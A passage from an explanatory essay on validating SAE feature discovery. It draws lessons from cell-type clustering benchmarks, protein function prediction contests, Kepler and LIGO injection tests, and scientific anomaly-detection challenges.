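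Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Its unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. A tester can check this by finding the main directions of one run's unstable arrows and measuring how much of another run's unstable arrows those directions account for.

This doesn't mean that most unstable latents are important discoveries. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable latents barely changed the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable latents to compensate for their lower activity. But this effect was averaged over ordinary text, so the measurement could miss a concept that matters in only a few documents.

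Discarding every feature that doesn't reappear would make a search likely to miss rare concepts. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of finding a rare feature. Twenty runs have an 88% chance of finding it at least once, but keeping only the latents that appear in at least half the runs will almost certainly exclude it. It is better to pool the latents from all the runs, merge the duplicates and use reappearance to decide which to examine first. The pool will contain more artefacts than a single run's list, so the latents that appeared only once need closer individual checks.

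## How genomics tests clusters and annotations

Biologists who search for new cell types also use unsupervised tools without a full list of right answers. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in thousands of individual cells. A body's cells have nearly the same genes but use different ones, so the counts are a good clue to each cell's type. Clustering then groups cells with similar counts, and a biologist proposes a cell type for each group based on its most active genes.

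### Old clusters as the right answer

To compare clustering methods, researchers usually take a published dataset and check each method's groups against the cell types recorded there. But those cell types may themselves have come from clustering the same data, so a new method can score worse where it improves on the old one. *ESCHR*, which introduces a clustering method of that name, notes that many widely accepted labels come from hierarchical clustering or manual labelling.

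Suppose a sample contains 50 B cells, 25 helper T cells and 25 killer T cells. An earlier method failed to separate the two types of T cell, so the published labels list 50 B cells and 50 T cells. A new method finds all three groups.

The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It looks at every pair of cells and counts the pairs that both groupings put together. It then subtracts the number that would agree by chance, given the sizes of the groups, and rescales the result so that identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0. The labels put 2,450 pairs together and the new method 1,825, all of which are also together in the labels. Chance alone would give about 903. The highest possible count is taken as the average of 2,450 and 1,825, or 2,137.5, so

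ARI = (1,825 − 903) / (2,137.5 − 903) ≈ 0.75

A method that repeats the old mistake scores 1. If the labels listed the three true types, the two scores would be reversed.

The results for ESCHR are weak evidence of this effect. It scored significantly higher than every rival on 21 synthetic datasets with known groups, but on 45 real datasets, its lead over agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, was not significant by ARI. *ESCHR* suggests that agglomerative clustering did relatively well because the labels came from a hierarchical procedure. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly.

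Labels that weren't produced by clustering can cause the same problem. In a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, ESCHR and most competing methods split the 1s into upright and slanted groups. The difference is real, but the split lowers the score because both groups are labeled "1".

### What a current benchmark measures

*scCluBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 clustering methods on 36 labelled datasets from human and mouse tissue. Its main score, accuracy, is the share of cells that match when each cluster is paired with at most one labelled cell type, using the pairing that matches the most cells. scCDCG had the highest average accuracy, at 81%, followed by scMAE at 78%. Louvain and Leiden, two standard methods, scored about 65%.

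This ranking is only a rough guide to how well the methods would find unknown types. For scMAE, Xu and colleagues set the number of clusters to the number of labelled types, which somebody looking for unknown types wouldn't know. They ran Louvain and Leiden with one fixed setting, without specifying the number of clusters. The benchmark's first author had also developed scCDCG, and the team tuned some of scCDCG's settings separately for each dataset.

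Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the rule for matching clusters to labelled types. On one set of mouse muscle cells with six labelled types, a method called DESC produced 12 clusters. Only one cluster could match each type, so at least six could not count as correct, and DESC's accuracy was 39%. Xu and colleagues also tried a second rule, which lists the 100 most characteristic genes of each cluster and assigns the cluster to the labelled type with the most similar list. This rule allows several clusters to match the same type, and under it DESC's accuracy was 93%.

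| Average accuracy on 12 datasets | One-to-one matching | Matching by genes |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionAE-sc | 79% | 86% |
| scMAE | 67% | 83% |
| scCDCG | 63% | 77% |
| DESC | 52% | 80% |

DESC rose from tenth to third among the 11 methods. Xu and colleagues regard the second rule as more biologically meaningful. But the reference gene lists come from the same labelled cells, so the rule doesn't provide independent evidence that the labels are right. Its main effect is probably to stop penalising methods for splitting a cell type into several clusters, as many-to-one matching does for SAE latents.

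Accuracy also gives rare types almost no weight. One pancreas dataset has 2,122 cells of nine types, two of which have only 3 and 21 cells. In a case study of this dataset, scCDCG's clusters led to correct identification of the seven larger types but neither rare one. Its average accuracy on it was still 93%, because missing all 24 rare cells lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

It therefore helps to check separately whether a method finds the right number of types. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested 14 methods this way in *Benchmarking clustering algorithms on estimating the number of cell types*, using cells drawn from a labelled mouse atlas. Some methods usually reported too few types and others too many. One method, SC3, agreed well with the labels overall but greatly overestimated the number of types.

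Some methods, including the popular Seurat, reported more types when Yu and colleagues gave them more cells of each type, even though the number of labelled types stayed the same. When some types were much rarer than others, most methods reported fewer types. Seurat's estimates then looked better because the two errors partly cancelled out. Yu and colleagues used the number of published labels as the true number of types, so some of the extra clusters may have been real subtypes.

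### Fixing the answer in the laboratory

A better answer key comes from deciding what goes into the sample. *Benchmarking single cell RNA-sequencing analysis pipelines using mixture control experiments* (2019) reports 14 datasets made from up to five cancer cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing. The project's data repository, *sc mixology*, describes three designs:

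- The researchers mixed whole cells from different lines and sequenced them one at a time.
- They put several cells, usually nine, into each well of a plate, using different combinations of three lines.
- They extracted RNA from three lines, mixed it in seven proportions, and diluted it to roughly the amount in a single cell.

In the first design, the researchers still had to work out which line each cell came from. *Decontamination of ambient RNA in single-cell RNA-seq with DecontX*, which reused the data, took the identities from Demuxlet, a program that tells the lines apart by small inherited differences in their genetic sequences. Clustering instead uses gene activity, so the identities don't depend on the method being tested.

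The third design can show whether a method recognises small differences. *Using mixtures of biological samples as process controls for RNA-sequencing experiments* (Parsons, Munro and colleagues, 2015) explains how the proportions of a mixture can serve as the truth. For example, if a gene has 100 copies in one sample and 20 in another of equal size, a mixture of that size with three parts of the first to one part of the second should have about 80. Some of the cell-line experiments also included artificial RNA added in known amounts, which works much like a planted feature.

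Mixtures can also expose false discoveries. *CellMixS* used 1,401 cells from an equal mixture of three cell lines, which the original team had sequenced with three different techniques. Because the mixture was the same for all three techniques, a large cluster with cells from only one technique reflects the technique rather than a cell type.

The main weakness is that the test may be too easy. Cancer lines from different patients can differ far more than neighbouring cell types in one organ, and equal mixtures contain no rare types. A tester could create a rare type by adding one cell of a particular line for every thousand others.

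Simulated cells are cheaper and can include more difficult structure. *ESCHR* used the simulator DynToy to create cells that were partly in one state and partly in another, with total RNA counts modelled on real data. In one dataset, ESCHR found all the true states but added two clusters where cells were moving between states. The answer key assigned each cell to the state it resembled most, so the extra clusters counted as mistakes, though an analyst might have found them useful. As with artificial activations, the results depend on what the simulator's designers thought to include.

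Clustering is only one step in the analysis. *pipeComp, a general framework for the evaluation of computational pipelines* (Germain, Sonrel and Robinson, 2020) tests whole sequences of steps, including the filters that remove damaged cells, on simulated cells and real cells of known identity. Testing the clustering alone could miss that a filter had discarded a rare cell type beforehand.

### Double dipping

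After clustering, biologists commonly test whether two clusters really differ. An ordinary significance test is misleading if it uses the same data that defined the clusters, a mistake called double dipping.

Suppose 100 cells of the same type have activity levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 for some gene. A clustering method asked for two groups puts levels 1–50 in one and 51–100 in the other. The averages are 25.5 and 75.5, and a standard t-test gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. But the clustering method created this difference by sorting the cells by activity level. If we instead split the cells by whether their level is odd or even, the averages are 50 and 51 and the p-value is about 0.86.

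In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated the problem using real cells. They divided 600 memory T cells, all of one type as far as anyone knew, into three clusters, and the usual test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair.

Dividing the cells into two halves doesn't solve this. In the example, an analyst could cluster the 50 cells with odd levels and find a boundary around 50. To test the clusters on the other 50 cells, the analyst has to assign each cell to a cluster by checking whether its level is above or below the boundary. The test then compares the same levels that were used to sort the cells.

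Gao and colleagues instead changed the question. Their test asks how often the difference would be this large among datasets that would have produced the same two clusters, if the clusters' true averages were equal. To find those datasets, they imagine pushing the two clusters together or pulling them apart and work out when the algorithm would still return them. In one illustration, the clusters' averages were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance D of 2.8 or more. The corrected p-value is then

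p = P(D ≥ 4) / P(D ≥ 2.8)

where both probabilities assume no true difference. If they were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 250, the p-value would be 0.25 instead of 0.001. For the 600 T cells, the corrected values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the sample contained 200 cells from each of three known types, all the corrected values were below 10⁻²⁷.

The correction can miss real differences. Gao and colleagues also clustered penguins by bill and flipper length, and for three pairs of clusters that contained different species, the corrected p-values were between 0.07 and 0.71. The method also assumes that measurements follow a bell curve. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets of counts with no real groups and found too many false positives.

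That study's alternative, count splitting, splits each cell's RNA counts instead of splitting the set of cells. If a cell has 12 copies of a gene, a random draw might put 7 in a training set and 5 in a test set. The analyst clusters the cells using the training counts and compares the clusters using the test counts. Each cell keeps its cluster, so the analyst doesn't have to assign the test data to clusters. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model, the two parts are independent given the cell's true activity level. A cell that had a high training count by luck is then no more likely to have a high test count. Count splitting kept false positives at the intended rate in the simulations. However, real counts often vary more than the Poisson model allows, and the two parts are then no longer independent.

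Another solution is to compare the real data with synthetic null data. ClusterDE, which Dongyuan Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates artificial cells that resemble the real ones but all belong to a single type. The analyst clusters the artificial cells, runs the same test on them as on the real cells, and keeps only the genes that differ clearly more between the real clusters than between the artificial ones. The method resembles the knockoffs described earlier for SAE latents, and its reliability depends on how well the artificial cells imitate a single real type.

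People searching text can make the same mistake. An analyst who clusters complaints by their wording and then tests whether the clusters differ in wording will nearly always find a difference. The analyst can avoid this problem by testing whether the clusters differ in something the clustering did not use, such as the size of the refund.

### A new cell in the windpipe

Even a valid test of the difference between clusters doesn't show that one of them is a new cell type. The pulmonary ionocyte, which two groups reported at the same time in 2018, illustrates what other evidence researchers need.

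Montoro, Haber and colleagues (2018), in *A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR-expressing ionocytes*, sorted 7,193 cells from the lining of mouse windpipes into seven clusters. Six matched known cell types, and the seventh resembled ionocytes, cells that transport salts in the skin of frogs and fish. Plasschaert, Žilionis and colleagues (2018), in *A single cell atlas of the tracheal epithelium*, found the same cluster in mouse cells and cultured human cells.

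The cells made up 0.42% of the mouse cells that Montoro and colleagues sequenced but contained 54% of the RNA copies of *Cftr*, the gene that causes cystic fibrosis when faulty. A sample of 1,000 cells would have contained only about four of them.

Both teams then tested the cluster with methods that did not rely on clustering:

| Question | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the cells present in intact tissue? | Montoro and colleagues bred mice in which cells using the gene *Foxi1* glow | About 1,000 such cells in each windpipe, without the markers of other types |
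| Where do they come from? | Montoro and colleagues marked stem cells in living mice and followed their descendants | New ionocytes came directly from these stem cells |
| Can one gene produce them? | Plasschaert and colleagues made human cells overproduce *FOXI1* | 23 times as many ionocytes |
| What happens without that gene? | Montoro and colleagues removed *Foxi1* from mice | *Cftr* activity fell by 88%, and the mucus became thicker |

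Plasschaert and colleagues also measured the electrical current through the CFTR channel in cells from seven donors. The current correlated strongly with the number of ionocytes (0.83). Its correlation with the number of ciliated cells, previously the suspected source, was weaker and not significant.

The experiments are much stronger evidence than the clustering alone. The glowing cells show that the cluster wasn't a sequencing artifact, and the *FOXI1* experiment shows that researchers could produce the cells on purpose. *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates*, a review, describes later studies that also found ionocytes.

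Such experiments are necessary because even a very distinctive cluster may not be a new type of cell. In the same work, Plasschaert and colleagues found a second unfamiliar cluster among the human cells. It had more highly specific genes than any other cluster, but they could not tell whether it was a new type that helps the immune system or merely cells under stress.

Researchers also had to revise their ideas about what ionocytes do. CFTR was known to help release fluid into the airways, so Lei, Traore and colleagues (2023) expected more ionocytes to mean more fluid. In *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia*, they report that more ionocytes meant less fluid, because ionocytes absorb it. There were earlier signs that the simple account was incomplete. Mouse cells without *Foxi1* had lost most of their *Cftr* activity, yet a current that a CFTR-blocking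 drug can stop increased. Montoro and colleagues compared this to the compensating currents in mice with a mutated *Cftr* gene. *Mucins and CFTR* mentions a study in which human cultures without ionocytes released chloride as well as before, while *Functional Consequences of CFTR Interactions in Cystic Fibrosis* reports that ferret cultures without them lost about 69% of their CFTR-related chloride current.

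The share of CFTR in ionocytes also depends on the tissue. According to *Puzzle resolved*, a commentary on the work of Lei and colleagues, secretory cells are the main type expressing CFTR in human airways because they far outnumber ionocytes. The ionocyte is still a real cell type, but researchers can confirm that a group of cells is real and be wrong about what it does, just as they can find a real latent and describe it incorrectly.

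### Scoring predictions against later discoveries

The ionocyte experiments took a lot of work for a single cluster. Protein researchers can check many predictions at once by waiting for other laboratories to publish new results.

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a series of competitions to predict what proteins do. The organisers publish a list of proteins whose functions no experiment has established. Teams submit predictions with confidence scores by a deadline. Over the following months, laboratories publish new experiments and database curators record the results. The organisers then score the predictions for proteins that gained annotations. They accept only annotations based on experiments, so a method cannot score well by matching another program's predictions.

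The delay makes it much harder to tune a method to the answers, since the answer key doesn't exist yet when a team chooses its settings. The safeguard is imperfect because a curator may later record an experiment that somebody published years earlier.

The main score, called Fmax, uses the same F1 formula as the tests of SAE latents. The organisers try every confidence threshold, calculate average precision and recall at each, and report the highest F1. Precision is hard to interpret because a missing annotation doesn't mean that a protein lacks the function. Suppose a method predicts ten functions for a protein and eight are right, but laboratories confirm only two of them before scoring. The measured precision is 0.2, although the true precision is 0.8. Christophe Dessimoz and colleagues raised this objection to CAFA in 2013. The problem affects every method, but it is especially unfair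 to one that correctly predicts functions nobody is studying.

The proteins that gain annotations are not a random sample either. In the first CAFA, which Predrag Radivojac and colleagues reported in 2013, the organisers released about 48,000 proteins and could score the predictions for 866 of them, or fewer than 2%. Laboratories tend to study proteins that already seem interesting or resemble well-known ones. Alexandra Schnoes and colleagues found in 2013 that 0.14% of articles provided the experimental annotations for 25% of the proteins in a major database. The methods and research interests behind a few large experiments can therefore strongly influence the score.

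For the third competition, the organisers reduced this bias by arranging their own experiments. Naihui Zhou and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had screened mutants across the whole genomes of a fungus and a bacterium. They tested which genes affect the formation of biofilms, the slimy layers in which microbes live, and in the bacterium they also tested which genes affect movement. A screen like this tests obscure genes as well as famous ones and gives negative results, so it can measure both completeness and reliability, but only for the functions that somebody chose to test.

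Concept discovery could use the same approach. A team could publish a dated list of its SAE's unmatched latents, with descriptions. A year later, it could ask other people who haven't seen the list to annotate new texts. Choosing the texts at random would avoid the bias towards popular subjects.

### Sparse autoencoders for proteins and genomes

Biologists have started to use SAEs on models trained on proteins and DNA. These models make good test cases because large databases describe many of the sequences position by position.

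In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They compared where each latent fired with annotations in the Swiss-Prot database, such as "binding site". Their version of F1 measures precision by amino acid but recall by annotated region. If a latent fires only on the most distinctive amino acid in a region of 100, its ordinary recall would be 1%, but their version counts the region as found. This suits discovery, because an analyst needs only one reliable signal to notice a region.

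In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched an annotation with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 46 of ESM-2's neurons. The latents in a layer covered at most 143 concepts, so latents often matched the same concept. The number of concepts is therefore the better guide to how much the SAE found. As a null control, Simon and Zou trained SAEs on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. These SAEs still had latents for individual amino acids but not for more complex concepts, which suggests that the complex matches depend on what ESM-2 learned.

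Even in the best layer, about three quarters of the 10,240 latents had no match above the threshold. Simon and Zou had a language model describe such latents and tested the descriptions on other proteins. The language model worked partly from existing database entries, so it could more easily identify a familiar concept missing from the list of annotations than one that biologists have not named.

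They also looked at proteins where a latent fired without the expected annotation. One latent, which usually fired on a short pattern called the Nudix box, also fired on a protein without that label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, listed the pattern in that protein. This is good evidence that the label was missing from Swiss-Prot and that the latent had correctly detected the pattern. But InterPro relies largely on recognising known sequence patterns, so the check did not establish what the protein does, and it could not have confirmed a pattern new to biology.

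In 2025, the team behind Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, ran a similar analysis with Goodfire. They looked for latents that were more active inside annotated stretches of DNA than outside them. One latent fired on prophages, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. It also fired on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. The latent might represent viral DNA in general, or it might respond to the two kinds of sequence for different reasons. A match with a database can't show which explanation is right, but changing the DNA and observing the latent can help.

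Other latents marked the boundaries of the protein-coding parts of genes, and the team applied them to the woolly mammoth genome. This shows that a known concept can carry over to another species. It is weaker evidence about the latents that matched no known concept, which need experiments more like those on the ionocyte.

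## How astronomy tests searches for unexpected objects

Astronomers also search for objects without a full list of what exists. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a PhD student, noticed some "bits of scruff" on the paper charts from a radio telescope. She knew the instrument well enough to tell that they weren't interference, and so discovered pulsars. Crawford, Norris and Polsterer (2016), in *WTF?*, argue that nobody could repeat this by hand with a modern survey. They expected the Evolutionary Map of the Universe (EMU), a survey with an Australian radio telescope, to detect about 70 million galaxies, compared with 2.5 million in all previous radio astronomy. At ten seconds per galaxy, one person would need nearly a century of working days to look at them all.

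Software therefore has to do most of the searching, and people usually write it to find objects they already know. *EMU* (2011) warned that a class of objects could remain undiscovered for decades because it didn't meet any astronomer's selection criteria. *Astroinformatics Challenges from Next-generation Radio Continuum Surveys* (2016) gives the example of a large ring that is half as bright as the noise in any one pixel. Neither a person nor standard software would see it. If the ring covers 400 pixels with independent noise, adding them up gives a signal of 200 and noise of 20 (√400), in units of the noise in one pixel, which is a clear detection. But a program can only add up the right 400 pixels if somebody has thought to look for rings.

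### Injecting artificial planets

The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years to find planets. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, and the dip repeats with every orbit. The team was looking for a known kind of object, but nobody had a list of the planets orbiting these stars, so the team had to estimate both the completeness and the reliability of its search.

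Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, describe the final catalogue. One program searched for repeating dips and found 32,534. A second, the Robovetter, tested each of them and accepted 4,034 as planet candidates. To find out how many planets these programs miss, the team used injection and recovery:

1. Invent a planet for each of 146,294 stars, with a random size and an orbit of up to 500 days.
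2. Add the planet's dips to the real pixel data for that star.
3. Run the same software on the altered data as on the originals.
4. Work out the share of artificial planets that the software recovers for each combination of size and orbit.

The dips should be added before the data is cleaned, because cleaning can erase a real signal. The vetting also has to be automatic. *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) explains that the statistical corrections depend on a uniform catalogue, and people could hardly judge tens of thousands of signals by the same standard.

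The search must detect a planet and the Robovetter must then accept it, so the overall completeness is the product of the two rates. If the search detects 60% of some kind of planet and the Robovetter accepts 75% of those, the overall completeness is 45%. The figures in the catalogue's abstract are for the Robovetter alone. Of the artificial planets that reached it, the Robovetter accepted more than 85% of those with orbits under 100 days. It accepted 76.7% of those that gave weak signals and had orbits of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars.

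Measuring a separate error rate for each kind of test also shows which tests to fix. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that the tests for eclipsing pairs of stars wrongly rejected about 1.3% of the artificial planets, while the tests for signals that don't look like transits wrongly rejected about 12%.

Someone validating an SAE could copy this procedure without training a language model to have a new trait. They could pick a random direction d and a set of texts, such as those that mention a lighthouse, and add s × d to the activations for those texts. They would then train the SAE on the altered activations and check whether any latent points along d and, if so, what description it gets. Repeating this with different strengths s and subjects of varying rarity would produce a map like Kepler's. As with synthetic data, though, the injected feature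 would have the form that SAEs assume.

### Turning the data upside down

To measure reliability, the Kepler team needed realistic data without any planets. They made it in two ways.

The first test was to invert each star's brightness record, so that dips became peaks. The software looks only for dips, so it should no longer find real planets. But noise that rises about as often as it falls still produces false dips.

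The second was to scramble the record by putting its four years in reverse order. This breaks the regular rhythm of a planet's dips but leaves the noise within each year intact. Anything the software accepts as a planet in either version should be a false alarm.

Neither version imitated the real data perfectly. The inverted data produced only about 60% as many signals as the real data, partly because some kinds of noise look different upside down. Inversion better reproduced a cluster of false signals that repeated about once a year, in step with the telescope's orbit, while scrambling better reproduced a broad excess of signals with long periods. Thompson and colleagues used both, after removing stars with known planets or eclipses that could have contaminated the results.

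Suppose the vetting program rejects 99% of the false alarms in such data. In the real data, it rejects 594 signals and accepts 30 as candidates. If nearly all the rejected signals are false alarms, there were about 594/0.99 = 600 false alarms, and the program accepted 6 of them. So 24 of the 30 candidates are real, and the reliability is 80%. This estimate is very sensitive to the rejection rate. If the true rate were 98%, the program would have accepted about 12 false alarms, and the reliability would be only 60%.

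Reliability was above 98% for Kepler's candidates with orbits under 100 days, but only 50.5% for the weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days, so about half of those candidates were probably noise. Planets like Earth fall in this range. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the estimated number of such planets changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a few candidates were real.

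These figures may be somewhat optimistic. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) notes that the team also used the inverted and scrambled data to set the Robovetter's thresholds. This is the same problem as tuning an SAE on the same labelled concepts later used to test it. After finishing its analysis, the team produced two more scrambled versions that could serve as a fresh test.

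### From 30 candidates to 60 objects

With both rates, astronomers can estimate how many objects exist, including the ones they missed:

number of real objects ≈ candidates × reliability / completeness

Suppose a search produces 30 candidates with a reliability of 80% and a completeness of 40%. About 24 of the candidates are real, and the search finds 40% of real objects, so there are about 24/0.4 = 60 real objects in total. Even if both rates were exactly right, chance would leave a range of roughly 41 to 79.

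This is best done separately for each kind of object. If 20 of the 24 real finds belong to an easy kind with 80% completeness and 4 to a hard kind with 10% completeness, the estimated total is 20/0.8 + 4/0.1 = 25 + 40 = 65. Applying the average completeness of 45% to all 24 would give only 53.

The correction covers only the kinds of object that researchers injected, as Thompson and colleagues say of their own measurements. Kepler's injected planets caused regular dips of constant depth, and the Robovetter rejected signals whose depth varied too much. But volunteers looking through Kepler's data by eye noticed one of its strangest objects, KIC 8462852 or "Boyajian's star", which dimmed irregularly, once by more than a fifth. The estimate of 60 could be correct for ordinary planets and still leave out every object of this sort.

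### LIGO's secret signal

Injection-and-recovery tests check software, but LIGO, which has gravitational-wave detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, has also tested the people who decide whether a signal is real. In September 2010, five years before the first real detection, a few members of the team secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave from two merging stars or black holes. Their colleagues knew that this might happen, but not when.

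Software picked up the signal within minutes. The analysts calculated that noise would produce a signal this strong less than once in 7,000 years, and they spent months checking the signal and drafting a paper. In March 2011, the team opened a sealed "envelope" and learned that the signal was artificial. Harry Collins, who proposed the experimenters' regress, followed the episode and wrote a book about it.

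The test showed that the team could turn a faint signal into a publishable claim. It is weak evidence about completeness, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any detection rate from about 21% to 100%. The signal was also a kind the team was looking for.

The figure of 7,000 years came from time-shifted data. A gravitational wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to travel between the two sites, so a real signal appears at both within that time. If analysts shift one detector's record by a second, any signals that line up must be coincidences. They can repeat this with many different shifts to get much more background data than they recorded.

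For the first real detection, in 2015, LIGO had 16 days of data and shifted one record in steps of 0.1 seconds. The roughly 13.8 million possible shifts gave the equivalent of about 600,000 years of background. No coincidence in this background was as strong as the real signal. The team had searched for three classes of signal, so it divided the background time by three and reported a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years.

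This method assumes that noise at the two sites is unrelated. If a disturbance affected both detectors at the same moment, shifting the records would move its two signals out of alignment, and the background estimate would not include it.

### Challenges with hidden surprises

The EMU team wanted to test methods of finding objects that nobody expected. Its project, WTF (Widefield ouTlier Finder), would hide simulated discoveries called "eggs" in real and simulated data. Only the organisers would know where the eggs were. Outside teams would search for them, and the methods that found the most would be judged the best. Crawford and colleagues planned four phases, ending with a search of the real survey, but had funding only for the first. Their paper is a proposal and has no results.

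*SPARKESX* (Yong, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to short radio signals. The researchers hid artificial signals in simulated and real data from the Parkes telescope in Australia. The single-beam simulations consist of one-second segments, a tenth of which contain a signal. The researchers published the answers with the data, so the test isn't blind and designers can tune their methods to it.

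They tested PRESTO, a standard program for finding pulses from space. Gas between the stars delays a pulse's lower frequencies in a predictable way, and PRESTO looks for that pattern. The unusual signals included pulses with the delay reversed, random curves, and pictures such as the Arecibo message that astronomers beamed into space in 1974. The table shows the results for simulations of an older and a newer receiver:

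| Hidden signals | Recall, older | Precision, older | Recall, newer | Precision, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pulses, no interference | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Varied known signals, with interference | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Unusual signals, with interference | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The second and third rows are a fairer comparison than the first and last. Comparing the first and last would exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity, because only the last row includes interference from sources such as phone links and satellites. Between the second and third rows, PRESTO was clearly worse at finding unusual signals with the older receiver but only slightly worse with the newer one.

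The researchers also looked at some of the data themselves. They found fewer simple pulses than PRESTO (a recall of 0.36) but did better on mixed signals hidden in real observations. PRESTO's interference filter had removed some bright, wide pulses that were easy to see, which shows that a step meant to clean the data can remove an obvious discovery.

Yong and colleagues admit that simulating unknown unknowns is "clearly impossible in a well-defined, quantitative manner", so their unusual signals are a sample of what astronomers could imagine.

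More than 600 teams took part in the largest recent effort, which Campolongo, Chou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science*. It had three parts, and in each the organisers knew the answers from information that the teams didn't have:

| Task | What was hidden | How the organisers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves | Simulated signals in real LIGO noise | They added the signals |
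| Butterflies | Hybrids between subspecies | DNA |
| Sea level | Days of flooding at 12 ports on the US East Coast | Water-level sensors at the ports |

To score an entry, the organisers set a threshold at which 90% of the ordinary cases passed as ordinary (95% for butterflies and sea level). They then counted the anomalies that also passed. They chose the winners using a final dataset that teams could not use during development.

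*DeepGrav* (Yan, Leung and colleagues, 2025) won the gravitational-wave part of the competition against 271 other teams with a score of 0.983. If the score follows the organisers' definition, the program detected 98.3% of the anomalies and raised a false alarm on 10% of the ordinary segments. In real data with one anomaly per 1,000 segments, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

The winning method learned from example signals, so it also wasn't really a search for the unexpected. Yan and colleagues first tried autoencoders, which learn to copy ordinary noise and should copy anything else badly. These couldn't separate signals from noise, so the team trained an ordinary classifier on the organisers' sample signals. The hidden signals included variations on those samples, but the result is still weak evidence that the classifier would detect a completely new kind of signal.

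The butterfly results show that such a method can fail on less familiar cases. Teams trained their programs on one species, then had to find hybrids in that species and in another that mimics its wing patterns. *Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering* (Ruan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of the top six teams. Each score is the chance that the program rates a random hybrid as more anomalous than a random ordinary butterfly, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.99 on the first species and from 0.35 to 0.89 on the second. Every team did worse on the second species, where three scored close to 0.5 or below it.

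### A dataset with nothing in it

In all these challenges, the searchers knew there was something to find. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a particle physics competition without that assurance. The organisers released three "black boxes", each with about a million simulated collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider, and only they knew what was inside. Entrants had to state how likely it was that a box contained no new particle and, if they thought there was one, its mass and how many collisions it had caused.

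| Black box | Contents | Results of blind entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 collisions with a new particle, similar to one in the practice data | Four of nine gave roughly the right mass |
| 2 | No new particle | Four of five reported one |
| 3 | 3,200 collisions with a particle that decays in two different ways | None of five found it |

The second box is the most useful for judging results from the others. It contained no particle, but four out of five methods reported one, so a report from the same methods about another box is weak evidence. All four false reports were at high masses, where there are few collisions and random clusters stand out.

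Some of the successes in the first box may have been luck. An entry counted as roughly right if its estimate of the particle's mass was within 200 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics) of the truth or within the entry's own margin of error. If guesses were spread evenly over a range of 4,000 GeV, one in ten would land within 200 GeV of the truth, so about one of the nine would be right by chance. One of the four successful entrants suspected that the program might not have picked up the real signal. Only one entry was also accurate about the particle's other properties.

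In the third box, neither type of decay was common enough on its own to produce a significant excess, so a method had to combine them. After the organisers revealed the answers, several more methods found the particle in the first box, but still none found the one in the third.

Kasieczka and colleagues also point out that the usual kind of anomaly detection doesn't suit this problem. A new particle wouldn't necessarily produce any collision that looks strange by itself. It would produce slightly more collisions of an ordinary kind than expected, which only a precise estimate of the expected number would reveal. The same could be true of text, where 150 complaints about a faulty zip in a month may be odd even though no single one is.

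### What searches of real archives found

Several teams have run anomaly detectors on real observations. Astronomaly, one of the best-known tools, ranks objects by how unusual they are. A person then rates some of them, and the tool adjusts its ranking to match that person's interests. In 2024, Etsebeth and colleagues used it on almost 4 million images of galaxies and judged 1,635 (82%) of the 2,000 highest-ranked objects to be anomalies. Of these, 1,609 were possible galaxy mergers and 8 were possible gravitational lenses, both familiar kinds of object. Only the other 18, fewer than 1% of the 2,000, looked like something new. They were previously unidentified objects with very unusual shapes.

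*Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) used AnomalyMatch, which also learns from a person's ratings. The European Space Agency announced in January 2026 that the search had taken two and a half days and that researchers had confirmed nearly 1,400 anomalies among the top-ranked images. More than 800 were new to the scientific literature. Most of the anomalies were merging or interacting galaxies, but a few dozen did not fit any known class.

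These counts don't show what the searches missed, and checking a random sample of the low-ranked images would hardly help. If somebody checked 1,000 of them and found no anomalies, up to 0.3% of the low-ranked images could still be anomalies (with 95% confidence). In an archive of 99.6 million images, that would be about 300,000 missed objects. Injecting artificial anomalies would be more informative, at least about anomalies of those kinds.

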